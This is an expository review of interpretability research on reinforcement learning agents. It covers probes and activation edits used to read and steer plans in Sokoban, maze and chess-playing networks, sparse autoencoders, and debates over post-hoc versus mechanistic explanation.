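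Suppose the engineer finds the part of the robot's network that responds to vests and concludes that the robot will drive towards a nurse who isn't wearing one. But another part might respond to faces. If the vest had always been enough to decide the robot's choice in training, the engineer could easily have missed the second part, and the prediction would be wrong. The robot may also have an emergency brake that works separately from the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge this kind of limit, since mechanistic research explains models rather than the whole systems that act in the world.

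Experiments on behaviour can reveal causes, as mechanistic research can. Moving the coin was a controlled intervention, and it showed that the coin's position had little effect on where the agent went. Zednik accepts that people can intervene by changing a system's inputs but expects changes to its internal states to be more wide-ranging and systematic.

Looking inside the network has a clearer advantage when faults are rare. Suppose the robot misbehaves for only one combination of ten yes-or-no features. Testing 100 of the 1,024 possible combinations at random would have less than a 10% chance of including the bad one. An engineer who found a part of the network that reacted to this combination could test that combination directly. The advantage isn't guaranteed, because finding such a part depends on the network and the engineer's tools.

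Most audiences cannot use a diagram of a network's parts, and Zednik assigns "how" questions mainly to developers. Other people can still benefit from the answers. If an engineer discovers that the robot relies on vests, the nurse only needs to know that it may not avoid her unless she wears one.

The argument is therefore right that behaviour in familiar situations is weak evidence about behaviour in unfamiliar ones, but it overstates how much knowing the mechanism helps. A partial account of the mechanism is most useful for choosing which new situations to test and what to change in the network. Predictions based on it about new situations are hypotheses until someone tests them.

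### Is mechanistic research post-hoc?

By timing it usually is, because researchers study the network after training and nobody built it to be readable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi nevertheless treat mechanistic interpretability as a third variety, beside models that are interpretable by design and post-hoc explanation. For them, post-hoc methods produce accounts that seem to correlate with a model's behaviour and may be "just-so stories", while mechanistic research tries to extract a structure that is already in the network. They require a mechanistic explanation to meet four conditions:

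- It is about the model itself, not the larger system around it.
- It refers to things that really exist in the model.
- It gives a chain of causes from input to output without unexplained gaps.
- Evidence could prove it false.

Lipton makes a similar distinction between transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what other information people can get from the model. He adds that the division is not absolute, since some post-hoc techniques are used to investigate what a model's parameters do.

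The disagreement largely disappears if people keep the timing of an explanation separate from its subject.

| | About behaviour | About inner workings |
|---|---|---|
| Policy built to be readable | A summary of what its rules lead it to do | The rules themselves and the order in which it applies them |
| Black-box policy, explained after training | A surrogate or a counterfactual state | An account of which parts of the network produce an action |

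Ayonrinde and Jaburi's description of post-hoc methods is also too harsh for some of them, such as counterfactual states, which people can test by experiment.

Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations also applies to mechanistic accounts of a black-box network, because researchers work these out after the network is trained. The accounts are usually simplified, so researchers have to check them against the network.

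## What studies of agents' internal workings have found

To find out what happens inside an agent's network, researchers usually start with a guess about what it represents. An engineer might guess, for example, that part of the delivery robot's network registers whether a person is present. The engineer can test this in four steps:

1. Put the robot in many situations and record its network's activations, the numbers that the network computes between input and output.
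2. Train a probe, a small classifier that tries to tell from the activations whether a person is present.
3. Change the activations so that the probe gives a different answer.
4. Check whether the robot changes its route as the guess predicts.

The probe has to be simple because a powerful classifier might compute the answer itself. *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents* explains that if a simple probe succeeds, the activations must already represent the information. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight and add the results. Researchers also try the same kind of probe on the raw input or on an untrained network. If it does equally well there, its success on the trained agent is not evidence of what the agent has learned.

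### Why a probe is not enough

A network can contain information that it doesn't use. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns that even a very accurate probe does not show that later steps of the computation depend on the information the probe detects.

Suppose two activations in the robot's network, a and b, are both 1 when a person is present and 0 otherwise. On a full battery, the network calculates the advantage of the long corridor from a alone:

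advantage = −2 + 5a + 0b

A probe can detect people perfectly from either a or b, so it cannot show which one affects the robot's choice of corridor. The engineer can find out by setting each to 0 while a person is present. Setting b to 0 leaves the advantage at 3, and the robot still takes the long corridor. Setting a to 0 instead lowers the advantage to −2, and the robot takes the short one.

When researchers intervene on an agent's activations, they also check whether random changes of the same size have the same effect, because a large enough change to almost any activations may disrupt the agent's behavior.

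### Finding a stored plan and changing it

People who explain an agent's actions by their expected consequences often assume that the agent looks ahead before it acts. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether this is true of an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

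The agent is model-free, meaning that its designers gave it no model for predicting the results of its actions. Earlier researchers had found that agents of this design solved more puzzles when given extra computing time before the first move. This looked like planning, but rules of thumb might have produced the same behaviour. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and lets them influence what it does.

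The network has three layers, which it runs three times before each move. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board, so the researchers guessed that the network stores its plan square by square. For each square, it might record the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. For either one, it could instead record that this will never happen.

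The researchers trained a linear probe for each of these two guesses on 3,000 games and tested it on 1,000 others. Each probe used 32 activations to choose among five possible answers, so it needed only 160 weights. The probes did far better than similar probes given the board itself. Adding the activations of neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network seems to store the information about a square at that square.

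When the researchers drew the probes' outputs as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed a plan of connected routes from boxes to targets. During the first few steps of a game, routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some games, a longer route replaced a direct one that could not work. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the arrows predicted its later actions more accurately.

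**The intervention.** To see whether the agent follows these routes, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short one. They then used the probe's own weights to rewrite the plan. The probe scores each answer by multiplying the activations g by that answer's weights w, so adding w to the activations raises the score:

w · (g + w) = w · g + w · w

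The researchers added the weights for "never" at squares along the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. They tested interventions on the agent's own route in 200 levels and on a box's route in 200.

| Route and weights added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
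|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe's weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe's weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random changes worked in up to a third of cases, perhaps because disturbing the squares on the short route is sometimes enough to make the agent avoid it. Changes based on the probe's weights worked much more often, which is strong evidence that the agent acts on the stored plan. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, since it is mainly examples of one route replacing another.

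### The same idea on harder levels

Bush and colleagues made their test levels by hand. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used difficult standard levels and an agent of the same design, with 1.29 million parameters. They changed the activations h only as much as necessary to bring the probe's score up to a chosen level α, where p stands for the probe's weights:

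h′ = h + p × max(0, α − p · h) / (p · p)

The table compares how well two probes predicted moves with how often an intervention changed the agent's action as intended. A probe's F1 score is high only if it finds most of the actual moves and makes few false predictions.

| What the probe reads | F1 score out of 100 | Action changed, average | Action changed, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where boxes will move | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
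| Where the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |

In the best case, an intervention counts as a success if it could produce at least one of the alternative moves without an obvious dead end. Interventions often failed when the new move would have left a box trapped.

The probe for the agent's own moves predicts them fairly well, but changing the internal activity it reads rarely changes what the agent does. Bush and colleagues had redirected the agent's route in more than 90% of trials, but they altered several squares at once in levels with two clear routes. Taufeeque and colleagues altered only the square where the agent or box was standing, which may have left the rest of the plan in conflict with the change.

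### How the network builds its plan

In a follow-up study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explained the weak result by examining the network's 96 channels one by one. Each channel is a grid of activations with one number per square. They found that 59 of them directly represent future moves. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number at a square means that the agent will push a box right from there.

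Researchers tested these labels by clearing what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Clearing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Clearing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference.

Editing the channels directly also controlled the agent better than editing through a probe. For the agent's own moves, the success rate was 53.2% with direct editing and 20.7% with a probe. The probes had given some weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. Some of the remaining failures happen because the channels for the agent's moves matter only when it is not pushing a box.

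Because each channel had a meaning, the researchers could read the weights between channels as steps in a procedure:

- The network marks squares next to boxes and targets as the beginnings of routes.
- It extends the routes square by square, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and favours straight lines over turns.
- Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase its last part, so another route can take over.
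- Where two routes conflict, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

To check the third step, the researchers changed the negative numbers at a wall to positive ones. The network then planned a route straight through the wall. In a larger test, the same change stopped the network from erasing a route in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold long-term plans, but in only 48.9% for channels that hold short-term plans.

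The account also helped researchers fix a failure. The agent had trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, and after they adapted its output to larger boards, it failed on long zigzag levels above 15 by 15. It failed because the numbers in the channels faded along a route as the route grew. Multiplying certain weights by 1.2 let the agent solve zigzags up to 25 by 25.

The two studies differ on whether the agent compares alternatives. In 2024, the researchers found no sign that it generates several plans and picks the one with the highest value, although they had low confidence in this conclusion. A year later, they described competing routes whose activations work somewhat like Q-values. In the earlier study, they had used a probe to look for the value of a plan, and their failure to find it turned out to be weak evidence that the agent had nothing similar.

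### Circling and short routes

The Sokoban agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points with every step. Taufeeque and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the agent circles to gain time to work out its plan.

Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When the agent was retrained with a low-penalty "wait" action, waiting replaced much of the circling. These behavioural tests show that the agent can use a pause instead of a circle. The probe for box moves shows that the agent's plan improves while it circles. The probe's F1 score was 51 when a circle began, compared with 68 at matching times in other games, and it then rose faster than usual.

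The agent usually takes the shortest route, and steps cost points, but it does not choose by comparing lengths. The 2025 study found that its path channels do not record how long a route is. Routes grow at a limited speed, so a short one usually connects first and suppresses its rivals. To test this, the researchers started the network with two partly completed routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of the target. The agent took the longer one. "It takes the first route to connect" covers this unusual case as well as ordinary levels, where "it takes the shortest route" is also a good description.

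### The maze and the coin

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of the cheese-seeking maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had used to study goal misgeneralisation. The agent was a network with 3.5 million parameters, and in training the cheese had always been in the 5-by-5 area at the top right of the maze. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues inspected the network's channels by hand and found a representation of the agent's goal. They could also steer the agent by editing its activations.

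In 2020, Hilton and colleagues studied the vision of a CoinRun agent. *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents* groups their work with saliency methods and cites it as an example of tracing an agent's failures to its focus on the wrong parts of a scene.

### Looking ahead in chess

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero's network without the separate program that normally searches through possible moves. The network has 109 million parameters and learned by imitating the results of an earlier version's searches.

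"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" mainly used activation patching to study the chess network Leela. The researchers took a chess puzzle and made a slightly altered copy, for instance with one piece added, in which Leela preferred a different move. They ran the network on the original puzzle but replaced its activations for one square, in one layer, with those from the copy. If the correct move then became less likely, the original activations must have carried information the network needed. To avoid picking up simple rules of thumb, they chose alterations that affected Leela strongly but a weaker network only slightly.

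In these puzzles, Leela moves, the opponent replies, and Leela moves again. The square where Leela's second move would land had an unusually large influence on its choice of first move. Patching that square in the tenth layer had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, the most influential other square in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%. A probe predicted Leela's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

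The squares of the opponent's reply did not have a similar effect, and Jenner and colleagues are unsure why. The reply may have been obvious in most of these puzzles. The result leaves open to what extent one player's network represents what another will do, which would matter for explaining teams of agents.

The study looked at one line of play and did not test whether Leela compares several lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found evidence that it does. He also found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves, though this depends heavily on the position.

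### Solutions that Leela finds and drops

We cannot always predict Leela's move from knowing that it looks ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In some puzzles, the winning move ranked first at a middle layer, but the network's final choice was a different move. They collected 8,648 such puzzles, and nearly the same criteria gave them 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved. Some of the abandoned moves were immediate checkmates.

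When researchers repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on chess puzzles that Leela got wrong, the look-ahead worked much as it did in the puzzles Leela solved. Leela also has a separate output that estimates who will win, and in 97.0% of cases this output rated the winning move above the one Leela chose. Someone who saw only the final move would conclude that Leela had missed the win.

The researchers suspected that Leela had learned to prefer safe play, because most of the dropped solutions involved sacrificing a piece and the later layers increasingly favoured moves that reduced the opponent's threats. Changing the activations to weaken this preference recovered 71.7% of the dropped solutions. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 more with the best version of the change, but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

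This is good evidence that the preference contributes to the failures. It is weaker evidence that the change simply undoes them, because with the same change Leela also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Bolder play may help with puzzles in general, since their solutions often involve sacrifices. The study also doesn't show how the network implements the preference.

### Looking for features without a guess

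Researchers can use probes to find only what they think to look for. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, is a second network that learns a set of features and describes activations as combinations of them, with only a few active at a time. Researchers then look at the situations in which each feature is active and try to interpret it.

*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the method to a game-playing agent. The autoencoder turns the activations h into features z, and rebuilds the activations from them as D(z). Training minimises the following sum:

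‖D(z) − h‖² + β‖z‖₁ + α‖G(z) − ℓ‖²

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations, and the second penalises active features. In the third, G predicts the agent's action scores ℓ from the features, which encourages features that are relevant to behaviour. Like b, such a feature could still be useful for predicting an action but not for producing it, so researchers would have to change the feature and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

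*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) presents a similar method for robots that follow written instructions. The method records whether a feature appears where the network processes the image, the instruction or the next action, which helps with interpreting the feature. A feature that turns on in the action part just before the gripper closes on a bowl probably concerns the grip, while one in the image part might only indicate that a bowl is there.

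### How much the studies explain, and at what cost

Taufeeque and colleagues believe their 2025 account is the most detailed so far for a network this complex, but they could not label 21 of the 96 channels. They also could not explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes its whole plan.

The findings on Leela cover a much smaller share of cases. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles, removed those that the weaker network could solve or that Leela got wrong, and kept about 22,500, or 2.5%. They chose these puzzles because look-ahead was especially likely there, and they do not claim that Leela uses it in every position. They also have no precise description of how the look-ahead works.

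This work demands more human effort than computing. All of Jenner and colleagues' experiments take about a day on a fast graphics processor. Neither they nor Taufeeque and colleagues, who inspected every channel by hand, report how long the people worked. If an expert needed ten minutes per channel, 96 channels would take 16 hours. At the same rate, a network with 100,000 features would take more than eight years of full-time work. These times are illustrative and leave out the harder task of working out how the parts interact.

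Once people know what to look for, they can automate some of the analysis. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote a program to label box and agent channels, and it matched their own labels with an F1 score of 73.7. They used it to find the same kinds of channel in four more networks of the same design. A network of a different design might have learned another procedure, although Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a second type of Sokoban network and in a simple version of Pac-Man.

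### Who can use the findings

Most of these results are for developers, but an operator could use the arrows that Bush and colleagues drew, because they show where the agent plans to push each box before it does so. In Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 study, a probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. The Sokoban studies did not test whether such a display helps people understand the agent.

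Domain experts can also learn from a network's internals if it represents concepts they can understand. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained probes for a wide range of human chess concepts. They found that AlphaZero had learned to represent many of these concepts by playing against itself, and they traced when and in which layers each one appeared.

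Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that people did not already have. They kept a concept only if they could teach it to another AI agent and it seemed to be missing from human games. Four leading grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated these concepts and got better at finding AlphaZero's moves. Four people are too few to say how well this would work for other players. The grandmasters learned from chess positions rather than a description of the network, so the researchers first had to turn what they found in the network into examples.
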